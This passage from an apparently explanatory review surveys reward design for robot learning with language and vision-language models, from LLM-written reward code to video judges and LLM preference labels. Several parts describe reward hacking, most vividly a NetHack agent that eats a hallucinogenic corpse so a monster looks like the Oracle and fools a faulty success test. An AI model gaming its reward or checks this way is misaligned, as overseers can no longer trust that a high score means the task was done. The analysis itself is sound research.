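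On the package task, RDA's policy reached full success by the second round, when its alignment with the instruction was only 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alignment then rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for alignment and Eureka 0.47, though RDA's success rate of 42% was slightly below Eureka's. The alignment gap was much smaller on 12 tabletop tasks, which have fewer strange ways to succeed. RDA scored 0.95 for alignment and succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 0.87 and 87% for Eureka.

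Lee and colleagues also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the package task and on plugging in a charger. Alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.35 when each policy started from the best policy of the previous round. Adding the video analysis raised it to 0.82. Then splitting the task into subtasks hardly changed alignment but raised the success rate from 83% to 100%.

GPT-4.1 produced the alignment scores by rating videos of the final policies. Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one in the loop to reduce bias, but both are OpenAI models making the same kind of judgement from the same kind of evidence. If they make the same mistakes, RDA would exploit those mistakes during the search and the evaluation would not detect them.

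BIRD's results suggest that such blind spots may include contact force and forward speed, which are hard to judge from a few frames. RDA performed less consistently on tasks where a robot assists a person, such as scratching an itch, which depend on contact force, and on humanoid walking and crawling, which depend on forward speed. The model that judged the videos also became less accurate as the policies improved, so a search that ranks rewards this way gets a weaker signal as it approaches a good policy. On high-scoring episodes, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for human raters.

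### When rewarding the goal directly fails

So far, the fitness function has been too sparse to train on directly. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a task where training on it fails for another reason. A simulated four-legged robot has to get its torso as high as possible. The default reward is the height of the torso, which is exactly what the test measures and is available at every step. Robots trained on it always stand as tall as they can and stay there, although jumping would score higher.

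A jump starts with a crouch, so the robot has to lose height for several steps before it gains any, and it gains none until it has learned to push off properly. Small changes to a standing policy therefore lower the reward, and the learning algorithm keeps the robot standing. A better reward function has to give credit for something other than the goal, such as the movements that lead to a jump.

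Zhang and colleagues searched for an agent that writes better rewards, rather than searching for this reward directly. Each agent is a program that calls Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In each of 100 iterations, the system makes a modified copy of an earlier agent and tests it. The modifications can also change the part of the program that makes modifications. For the robotics tests, the agents had to write rewards that taught the robot to walk forward. Over the iterations, the agents accumulated notes on which simulator variables exist and how to scale reward terms, and their code stopped failing to compile.

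The height task came only at the end. The selected agents had to write a reward for it without first training policies and revising the reward, and they almost always wrote one that led to jumping. Their median score over five runs was 0.372, compared with 0.348 for the default reward and 0.060 for the agent the search started from. The gap between 0.372 and 0.348 is small for such a visible difference in behaviour. An older version of the system, with improvement instructions the researchers had hand-tailored to the task, also reached 0.348 and often produced a standing robot. With five runs each, the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

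The default reward is the more instructive half of the result for reward design in general. A practical reward must state the objective correctly and guide training towards it. The default reward stated the objective completely, with no error to exploit, but it guided training badly and the policy learned the wrong behaviour.

### Taking the loop to real robots

All of these searches train policies in simulation, where a robot can fall millions of times without damage. A policy that depends on the simulator's exact friction or motor strength may fail on a real robot. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies such quantities during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of values. Someone has to choose that range. If it is too narrow, the policy remains fragile, and if it is too wide, the policy may learn nothing or become overcautious.

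DrEureka, a 2024 extension of Eureka, has the language model choose the randomisation settings as well. As BIRD describes it, the reward search runs as before, except that the prompt also asks for stable and smooth motion. The system then varies one physical quantity at a time to find where the trained policy stops working. If a walking policy stays up on a fairly slippery floor but falls on ice, the range for friction ends somewhere between the two. The model receives these ranges and writes several settings within them. The system trains a policy on each, and the researchers compare the policies on the real robot.

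The reward is thus finished before the robot moves, and results on the hardware are not used to revise it. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) identify this limitation and run the whole loop on physical robots. They gave coding agents (language models that write and run programs on their own) control of up to eight stations, each with two robot arms. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie.

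A real robot has no simulator to report whether a pin is in its hole, so the agents first have to build a success detector. A person records a few minutes of successes and failures, labels them, and specifies how accurate and how fast the detector must be. The agent then writes programs and tests them against the recordings. For fastening a zip tie, it used an image segmentation model to find the strap and the head of the tie, then checked from two camera angles that the strap passed through the head, since a single view can be misleading. It also got the check to run in under 150 milliseconds. For the pins, its detector combined the camera image with the depth of insertion and the force on the gripper.

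The labelled recordings serve as a test set. The agent may not train on them or change how the system computes accuracy, but it may study the cases it got wrong and try again. After many attempts, accuracy on those few minutes of recordings is likely to overstate accuracy on new episodes. Xiao and colleagues then freeze the detector, so any remaining errors affect later stages.

In ENPIRE, the agents revise almost everything except the reward, which the frozen detector sets to 1 for success and 0 for everything else. This reward was hard to learn from in the peg-and-hole example, but ENPIRE makes it usable without shaping it. Between attempts, a program the agents wrote picks up a pin and holds it just above the hole, so that even clumsy movements sometimes succeed. The agents can also use demonstrations and change the learning algorithm. In one series of pin-insertion runs, the single most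 useful idea was to keep the policy close to recorded behaviour during reinforcement learning, which raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points.

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, where a success means completing the task within eight tries. The choice of model mattered more on hardware than in simulation. Agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 all solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two of the three failed on the real robot.

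### How the variants compare at equal cost

Each of these papers reports an improvement over Eureka or another baseline, but they use different models, tasks and amounts of training. BIRD's main comparison, which covers 21 tasks, removes most of those differences. Each method uses the same language models and learning algorithm and, with one exception, trains eight candidates in each of five rounds, or 40 policies per search.

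Under these conditions, most of the published methods were hard to tell apart. REvolve performed best, leading on three of the four groups of tasks but falling behind RDA on the humanoid. It keeps several separate populations of rewards and combines the good ones, whereas Eureka keeps only the best one. RF-Agent, which organises the search as a tree so that it can return to earlier ideas, showed no consistent advantage over Eureka.

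BIRD's developers then started from RDA and tried 24 sets of changes on four tasks. In the final version, the model describes its design before coding it, the video judge receives some of the simulator's state, and a new reward replaces the current best only if it beats it. This version ranked above every published method in the comparison except REvolve, although its searches never used the benchmark's score. A variant that used a score supplied with the benchmark ranked above all of them, including REvolve. Both rankings held when the developers left out the tasks they had used for tuning. This small, partly manual search over simple settings improved results more than most of the field's new search algorithms had.

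CARD writes one reward per round and, before training, checks whether that reward scores successful stored episodes above failed ones. If it doesn't, CARD skips the training run. CARD used about a tenth as much simulated experience as the other methods and performed worse, but the gap was smaller than one would expect with so much less experience.

### What a search costs

Eureka still uses the inner loop of reinforcement learning that made early IRL computationally demanding, and runs it up to 400 times for a single task. This is now practical because simulators such as Isaac Gym run thousands of copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor (GPU), which Ma and colleagues say can speed up policy learning by up to three orders of magnitude.

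Computing time still varies widely with the robot. The figures for BIRD below give the average computing time per search for each group of tasks.

| Search | Policies trained | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, tabletop task | 20 | 20–40 GPU-hours |
| Lee and colleagues, humanoid task | 40 | 240–360 GPU-hours |
| BIRD, robot arm | usually 40 | about 5 hours on 8 virtual processor cores |
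| BIRD, assistive robot | 40 | about 7 GPU-hours |
| BIRD, humanoid task | 40 | about 24 GPU-hours |

The two humanoid rows differ by a factor of ten or more largely because Lee and colleagues trained each policy for ten million simulated steps and BIRD's developers for one million. The tasks and GPUs also differed. At ten million steps per policy, a search for one humanoid task occupies a single GPU for ten days or more. Lee and colleagues found that cutting the number of candidate rewards per round from eight to one lowered the success rate in their test from 100% to 20%.

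The language model is a small part of the cost. BIRD's searches used about 1.5 million tokens each on average. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full run of Eurekaverse, a related system that generates training environments, costs about $15 in language model fees and occupies eight GPUs for 24 hours. The paper argues that writing programs for robots is becoming cheap, while finding out what the programs do remains expensive.

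Hyperagents uses far more language model tokens, about 33 million per run to modify the agents, and its evaluations can require training up to 600 policies. The finished agent can then write a reward for a new task without a search, so the method could be worthwhile for someone with many tasks but would be wasteful for someone with one.

On real robots, the scarce resource is time on the hardware. ENPIRE's agents needed more than an hour and a half to reach near-perfect pin insertion with one robot. With eight robots they needed about 40 minutes, or more than five robot-hours in total. For block pushing, going from one robot to eight cut the time from about five hours to two but raised the total from 5 robot-hours to 16. The robots also spent a larger share of their time idle as the fleet grew, because the agents were busy reading one another's results.

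## Vision-language models that score what the robot did

Reward code needs a measurement for every quantity it uses. On ENPIRE's real robots, this meant building a success detector for each task. A VLM might make this step unnecessary because it can score camera images against a sentence describing the task, without anyone having to define a variable for how far a drawer is open or whether a cloth is folded.

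### Matching images to a sentence

The simplest scores come from CLIP, a model with one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than a written answer. An embedding acts as a direction in a space with many dimensions, and CLIP's developers trained it on captioned images so that the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions.

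Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the match between the two directions as the reward:

$$R(s) = \frac{t \cdot v(s)}{\lVert t\rVert \, \lVert v(s)\rVert}$$

Here $t$ is the embedding of the task sentence and $v(s)$ is the embedding of the camera image in state $s$. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

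The researchers gave a simulated humanoid eight tasks, each specified by a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Its success rate was 100% on five of them (kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits), 64% on putting its hands on its hips, and 0% on crossing its arms and standing on one leg. One researcher judged success from the videos, counting an episode if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The researchers suspect that the robot's round feet make standing on one leg impossible in this simulator. CLIP may not be able to tell crossed arms from ordinary standing, because the two look similar.

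The images also had to look realistic. With the simulator's default colours and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and moving the camera as well raised it to 100%.

Part of an image's embedding reflects things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the background. To reduce their influence, Rocamonde and colleagues added a sentence for the scene without the goal, "a humanoid robot". With every embedding scaled to length 1, and with $g$ for the goal sentence and $b$ for the baseline sentence, the reward becomes:

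$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \alpha\,P(v) + (1-\alpha)\,v - g \big\rVert^2$$

$P(v)$ is the point closest to the image's embedding on the line through $b$ and $g$. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to the plain cosine, and at $\alpha = 1$ the reward depends only on the image's position along that line. Intermediate values mostly worked best for kneeling, presumably because the line between the two sentences' embeddings doesn't capture everything relevant to the task. The success rates above came from the plain cosine.

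Many tasks depend on movement, so *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) embeds a video of the whole episode rather than a still image. It uses a model trained on clips of people doing everyday activities. The robot receives a reward only at the end of the episode, equal to the dot product of the video's embedding and the task's embedding. When the researchers instead used CLIP on the final frame, the reward gave no useful signal.

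RoboCLIP can take either a sentence describing the task or a video of someone doing it, so it could be compared directly with IRL. GAIL and AIRL, two IRL methods that train a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the robot's, received one demonstration each, including the simulator's exact states. RoboCLIP computed its reward from video alone, and its policies did two to three times as well before any training on the true reward. But learning from a single demonstration is very hard for GAIL and AIRL, which normally need many. The comparison is good evidence that pretraining on video can make up for missing demonstrations, but it doesn't show much about which method is better when there are plenty. Sontakke and colleagues also chose their best policy using the true task reward, which a real robot would not have.

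A demonstration video doesn't show which parts of the movement matter. This ambiguity also exists in IRL. One demonstration of opening a hinged cabinet included a twirl of the wrist. The trained robot copied the twirl, missed the handle and opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, examined why CLIP often gives poor rewards for robot arms. When they embedded images of five simulated tasks from three camera positions, the embeddings clustered by camera position and not by task. During an expert's successful button press, CLIP's score fluctuated and often fell as the arm approached the goal. They fine-tuned CLIP on 500 images to separate the contents of a scene from the viewpoint, split each task into stages, and suppressed low scores, which a robot could otherwise collect by making irrelevant movements. On eight tasks, the resulting policies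 did about as well as policies trained on the benchmark's handwritten reward. However, the method needs a goal image for each stage as well as a sentence. The researchers collected the images by hand, but showed that an image generator can also supply them.

### Asking whether the task succeeded

Researchers can ask a VLM that answers in text whether the robot did the task. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, a DeepMind VLM, on questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" People watched recorded episodes and marked the first frame in which the task was complete. The researchers then cut the episodes into short clips and labelled each clip "yes" if it ended in success and "no" otherwise. For a simulated household, about 547,000 episodes yielded 1.4 million clips.

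They also trained detectors for a real robot arm and for videos that people recorded with wearable cameras. In the household and on the arm, the Flamingo detectors beat detectors designed for each setting when the wording of the task or the view was new. The wearable-camera videos remained difficult. Pretraining thus helped with unfamiliar words and scenes, but people still supplied the judgements of success.

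The answers for separate clips have to be combined into a verdict on the episode. For the robot arm, an episode counted as a success if the first clip showed the task unfinished and the last showed it finished. In the household, where success could mean a behaviour and not just a final state, a "yes" for any clip was enough. The household rule magnifies false positives. If a failed episode has ten clips and the detector has an independent 5% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each, the episode has about a 40% chance of passing.

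Du and colleagues measured only the detectors' accuracy and, as Rocamonde and colleagues point out, did not use them to train policies. Their results therefore don't show how accurate the detectors would remain when judging a policy optimised to satisfy them.

### Estimating progress without further training

Unlike a "yes" or "no" at the end, a progress score can give credit for gripping the handle of a drawer that stays shut.

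*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which gives a VLM the frames of an episode in shuffled order and asks it for a numerical score of how complete the task is in each one. The frames are shuffled because a model given them in order could output steadily rising scores without using what the frames show.

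Researchers usually test such scores by ranking the frames by score and comparing that ranking with the frames' true order. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on 33 robot datasets. GVL reached 0.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.22 with Qwen3-VL-8B and about zero with Molmo2-8B, two smaller models with public weights.

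Chen and colleagues suspected that the smaller models understood the videos and were just bad at writing numbers. Their method, TOPReward, therefore doesn't ask for one. The prompt contains the video so far and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, then asks whether the statement is true. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it produces one, and TOPReward reads off the probability of "True":

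$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

If this probability rises from 0.02 near the start to 0.6 at the end, the score rises from −3.9 to −0.5.

With Qwen3-VL-8B, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.87, slightly above the 0.84 of *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a model fine-tuned to score robots. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TOPReward's correlation was 0.43, lower than GVL's. This may be because Gemini's interface puts every prompt into a chat format, which also hurt the open models when the researchers tried it.

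A high correlation on these tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recordings were successful demonstrations, and a score that only counted the frames would get a perfect 1. Chen and colleagues recognised this problem, so they also scored finished videos against the instructions for other tasks. They report that the score does depend on what the robot was asked to do.

Their progress curves can also mislead, because they rescale each episode so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Even a failed episode therefore reaches 1 at some point, and only the raw scores can distinguish it from a success.

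### Making failures out of successes

The alternative is to fine-tune a VLM on episodes that already have scores. But most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on successes does not learn to give low scores. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failure examples from their existing videos.

Their first method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if the instruction was to do that, a partial success if it was "place pepper in the shelf", since the robot did move the pepper, and a failure if it was "clean the pot on the stove". To produce such instructions in bulk, GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans several ways it could fall short of an instruction. A small Qwen3 model then writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checks the instructions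 and rejects inconsistent ones.

The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. If the recording stops when the gripper has only just reached the pepper, the task is unfinished. GPT-5 mini checks these scores too. Every score follows the same rubric, which considers only the final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the task |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
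| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

In a simulation experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a VLM to predict either success or failure, a continuous progress score, or one of five progress levels, and trained policies on each type of prediction. Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's own reward, while the success-or-failure predictions worked much worse. The researchers chose the five levels because people can label them more consistently than a continuous scale.

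Most of the videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from many laboratories. The rest came from RoboArena, where people had scored robots' real successes and failures. The relabelling and cutting produced 45,072 training examples, which the researchers used to fine-tune two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Training without the artificial failures raised the 4B model's average error on the full test from 0.85 to 1.45 levels, although its error on RoboArena hardly changed. The original Qwen3-VL 4B, with no robot training, had an error of 1.03, so fine-tuning on a dataset dominated by successes made the model worse at scoring robots in general. Removing only the shortened videos raised the error from 0.85 to 1.08.

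### How accurately the models scored robots

The test set, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. Each of 22 models, including the two RoboReward models, saw the instruction and the video and gave a score from 1 to 5. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \hat r_i - r_i\rvert$$

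The overall figure averages this error across the datasets in the benchmark.

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
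| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

If the five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. Four of the 22 models did worse than that.

RoboReward 8B beat GPT-5 clearly but GPT-5 mini only narrowly, and GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it helped to create the artificial failures and was used to filter them. One person then checked each test example with GPT-5 mini's explanation of the score in view. Examples that GPT-5 mini would have scored differently were therefore less likely to reach the test. On RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than two untrained Qwen models.

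Errors also varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on a set of two-armed towel tasks. Gemini 3 Pro ranged from 0.28 to 1.79. A robot maker would need to know the error for their own robot, camera and task, which the overall ranking doesn't show.

Newer models have superseded all the general models in this test, the most recent of which were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so the ranking is a poor guide to how current models would do. Even within the test, though, newer models were not reliably better, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both had higher errors than GPT-5.

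### Training a real robot on the scores

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling open a drawer. They started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations and rarely succeeded at either. They adjusted this policy with reinforcement learning, using one reward at the end of each episode. The reward came from a person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. They tested each resulting policy 20 times per task.

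| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward produced most of the improvement that a human judge did, without anyone having to watch the robot. The exact gaps are uncertain with 20 trials. On the monkey task, success rates of 75% and 50% correspond to 15 and 10 successes, and on the drawer task the two rewards differed by only two successes. Gemini's reward failed more clearly on the monkey task, with only two successes.

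On the benchmark, Gemini's average error was only about a quarter of a level higher than RoboReward's, but some of its individual errors were much larger. It gave 5 out of 5 to an episode in which the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. When the researchers asked it to describe the first video, Gemini wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. It had identified the objects correctly but described a typical ending to the task.

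### Taking progress labels from the clock

RoboReward gives one score per episode. Other fine-tuned models score a robot while it works, which requires many more labels. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the most common way to produce these labels automatically, which is to assume that later frames of a successful demonstration are closer to completion.

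In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used this method on videos from 24 sources, including real robots, simulators and people handling objects. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and labelled them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then trained three separate versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on these frames, one to estimate progress, one to detect completion and one to say which of two frames is closer to the goal.

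Such labels don't require human annotation, but real tasks don't advance at a constant rate. A robot may spend half an episode lining up a peg and then insert it in a second. If it has to pick up several objects in turn, the first pick can look almost the same as the second, although the second is further along in the task. The survey concludes that a model needs some memory of what has already happened to tell such states apart.

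According to the survey, Robometer trains one model to estimate progress, detect success and choose the better of two episodes. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on 35 million samples to estimate how much progress a movement made. The model compares images from before and after the movement, along with images of the start and the goal. Tan and colleagues turn these estimates into a reward using a form of shaping that, like the 1999 method, is designed to leave the best policy unchanged.

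### Why an accurate score can be a poor reward

Suppose that two models score a robot as it opens a drawer, and that the robot's reward is its score at the end of the episode:

| True progress | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

Model B is four times as accurate as Model A, but a robot trained on it gets the highest score by leaving the drawer three-quarters open. Model A is wrong almost everywhere, but its score keeps rising until the drawer is fully open, so the robot learns to finish the task. Training depends on whether better behaviour scores higher than the alternatives the robot actually tries, which average error doesn't measure. Even a perfectly accurate score can be too sparse to learn from if it changes only at the very end.

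In practice, accuracy and usefulness often improve together. RoboReward compared versions of a VLM from different points in its fine-tuning and found that, in simulation, more accurate versions trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This supports using a benchmark to choose between versions of one model, but it's weaker support for comparing models that work in different ways.

Even within one family of models, policy success can jump abruptly as the reward improves. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four sizes of CLIP on the kneeling task. The reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with size, but policies trained with the three smaller models never succeeded, and the policy trained with the largest always did. Nobody could have predicted from the agreement alone at which size the policies would start to succeed.

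Wu and colleagues compared different kinds of progress model directly. They began with a policy that succeeded 55.6% of the time on a set of simulated tasks, and trained it further on each model's scores:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

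TOPReward had ordered frames slightly better than Robometer in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but training on it made the policy worse. So did training on RoboReward's scores, even though they had worked well on the real arm. RoboReward's poor result may be partly because it was trained to judge finished episodes, while Wu and colleagues asked it for a score every ten steps and repeated that score as the reward until the next one.

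I would not put much weight on the ranking of the top few methods, because each figure comes from a single trained policy, the spreads overlap, and Wu and colleagues designed both the experiment and the winning model. Even the simulator's own reward added only five points, which leaves little room to separate the methods.

The winning model was also not very accurate. Its mean error was 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.378 for the untrained Qwen3-VL. If the test frames were spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the training frames were, a model that always answered 0.5 would have a lower error than either, about 0.27, even though a robot can't learn anything from a constant score.

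Speed also matters. The model took about 0.36 seconds to give a progress score, but about seven seconds to compare two frames because it wrote out its reasoning first. The experiment ran for about 768,000 steps. With one query every ten steps, handled one at a time, the progress scores would take nearly eight hours and the comparisons more than six days.

Scores can also help without serving as a reward during training. On four real tasks, Wu and colleagues recorded 60 attempts by an existing policy and scored them afterwards. They included the best attempts more than once in the training data, cut promising ones off soon after their score peaked, discarded the rest, and trained the policy to copy what remained. The scoring delay doesn't matter in this setup, and the scores only have to be good enough to identify the better recordings.

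| Task | Before | Selected by untrained Qwen3-VL | Selected by Large Reward Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe into bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can onto cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Tissue out of box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The fine-tuned model improved all four policies. The untrained model gave the best result on the tissue task, but on the drawer task its selections cut the policy's successes by more than half.

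## Language models that compare behaviours

A progress score is useful only if the model uses the scale consistently across frames and episodes, which many VLMs fail to do. Choosing the better of two attempts doesn't require a scale. Researchers had trained reward functions on people's choices for years before language models could replace the people.

### From choices to a reward

Suppose that a judge looks at two recorded stretches of behaviour, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one. The reward function is a neural network, and $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the total rewards it currently gives the two recordings. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts these totals into the probability that the judge picks $A$:

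$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference matters.

The exponential form is the same as in Ziebart's version of IRL, but the denominator has only two terms, whereas Ziebart's has one for every possible route.

Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities agree with the judge's choices. For each labelled pair, the loss is

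$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picked $A$ and 1.31 if the judge picked $B$. In the second case the network's ranking was wrong, so training moves the two scores closer together and eventually reverses their order. If the judge has no preference, some methods use the average of the two losses, which is lowest when the scores are equal.

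The trained network can score any state, including ones the judge never saw, and a standard learning algorithm trains the policy on those scores. But each of the judge's choices carries at most one bit of information, so the network needs a great many of them. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to replace the human judge with a model.

### Verdicts on a negotiation

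Early work that used a language model as a judge had it assess one episode at a time. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's objective and what had happened in the episode, then asked whether the behaviour met the objective. They converted "yes" to a reward of 1 and "no" to a reward of 0.

In one experiment, researchers trained agents to negotiate with a partner over books, hats and balls in a particular style. They had exact definitions of four styles to check the results against. A competitive agent, for instance, ends with more points than its partner. GPT-3's prompt omitted the definition and gave three example negotiations, each with a "yes" or "no" and a short explanation. GPT-3's labels were right 90% of the time on average. Agents trained on those labels showed the intended style 80% of the time, compared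 with 84% for agents trained on the exact definitions. A small classifier trained on the same examples was right 50% of the time, and its agents showed the intended style 33% of the time. The classifier needed hundreds more examples to label as accurately as GPT-3.

For one style, "versatile", the classifier labelled about as accurately as GPT-3 by answering "no" 96% of the time, but this left the agent with almost no reward to learn from.

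In a game about splitting a sum of money, GPT-3 could infer which offers a user would reject from a single example with an explanation. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by about 32% on average.

Kwon and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on classic two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma, giving it an objective but no examples. Agents trained on its labels always reached a correct outcome when the objective was the highest total payoff or equal payoffs, and did so 75% of the time for two harder objectives. When the researchers shuffled which payoffs went with which moves, GPT-3's labels became less accurate for most objectives. They suspect that the usual versions of the games were in its training data, so it was probably recalling some of its answers rather than working them out from the payoffs.

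Finally, ten people picked a negotiating style of their own and labelled three examples. They rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, against 1.56 for agents trained with the labels reversed. The users' wishes clearly had some effect on the agents, but agents trained to do the opposite are a weak baseline.

### Learning NetHack from its messages

NetHack is a dungeon game that takes tens of thousands of steps or more to win, so judging only the final result would make it hard to tell which steps were good. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare single events instead. As captions for these events, they used the short messages that the game shows on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!"

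The researchers first recorded games by agents that were learning to maximise the game score, then drew 500,000 pairs of screens from the recordings. For each pair, Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, received the two messages. The prompt told it to summarise what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages and answer 1, 2 or neither. A small network then learned a score $r_\phi(m)$ for each message $m$ from these preference labels. The agent's reward was

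$$r(m) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(m)\,/\,N(m)^3 & \text{if } r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, so the second appearance earns an eighth of the first and the third earns a twenty-seventh. The threshold $\epsilon$, set at the median score, removes the lower half, which the researchers considered too noisy to use. The division by $N(m)^3$ was essential. Without it, the agent kept going back to messages about armour and weapons, which Llama 2 favoured even though the agent had no actions for using those items.

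Agents trained on this reward alone reached higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both scored highest. The score-trained agents rushed down the dungeon, where each level brings points but also stronger monsters, and died early. The Motif agents fought more, gained experience and lived longer. Their reward also arrived sooner. Opening a door adds nothing to the game score, but a language model trained on human writing can associate doors with new rooms and treasure.

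The method also drew on knowledge of the game from outside the language model. The default prompt recommended killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs, and the recordings came from agents trained on the score. Klissarov and colleagues tested the effect of each. Without hints in the prompt, the agents still played well, though less well than with them. Removing the pairs from the highest-scoring recordings made little difference until few pairs were left.

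Motif's reward also made agents less likely to kill the pet that each player starts with, which earns points in the game. Agents trained on the score killed the pet in 99.4% of games. Agents trained on the Motif reward did so in 33.4%, although that figure varied widely between training runs.

Adding a sentence to the prompt changed the style of play. Compared with the prompt without hints, a request to prefer gold led agents to collect 106% more of it, a request to prefer combat led to 150% more kills, and a request to prefer going downstairs led to only 17% more descents. The combat request had the side effect of rewarding attacks on the pet. When labelling, Llama 2 tended to choose longer messages, which nobody had requested.

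### Finding the Oracle by hallucinating

The hardest task in the study was finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The game gives a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on the sum of this reward and the Motif reward succeeded in about 30% of games, but they almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to wait for a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then kill it and eat the corpse. Hallucination makes monsters look like other characters. The agent then stood near a monster without fighting back, and if the agent survived long enough, the monster came to look like the Oracle. The environment's test for success checked only which character appeared to be nearby, so the agent received the 50 points.

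Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards which each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own lead to unacceptable behaviour when added together. This description slightly understates the flaw in the task reward, which had a faulty test for success from the start. Agents trained on the task reward alone didn't exploit the fault, but they made no real progress towards the Oracle either. With the Motif reward, the agent learned to survive thousands of turns and kill monsters, and those skills let it exploit the fault.

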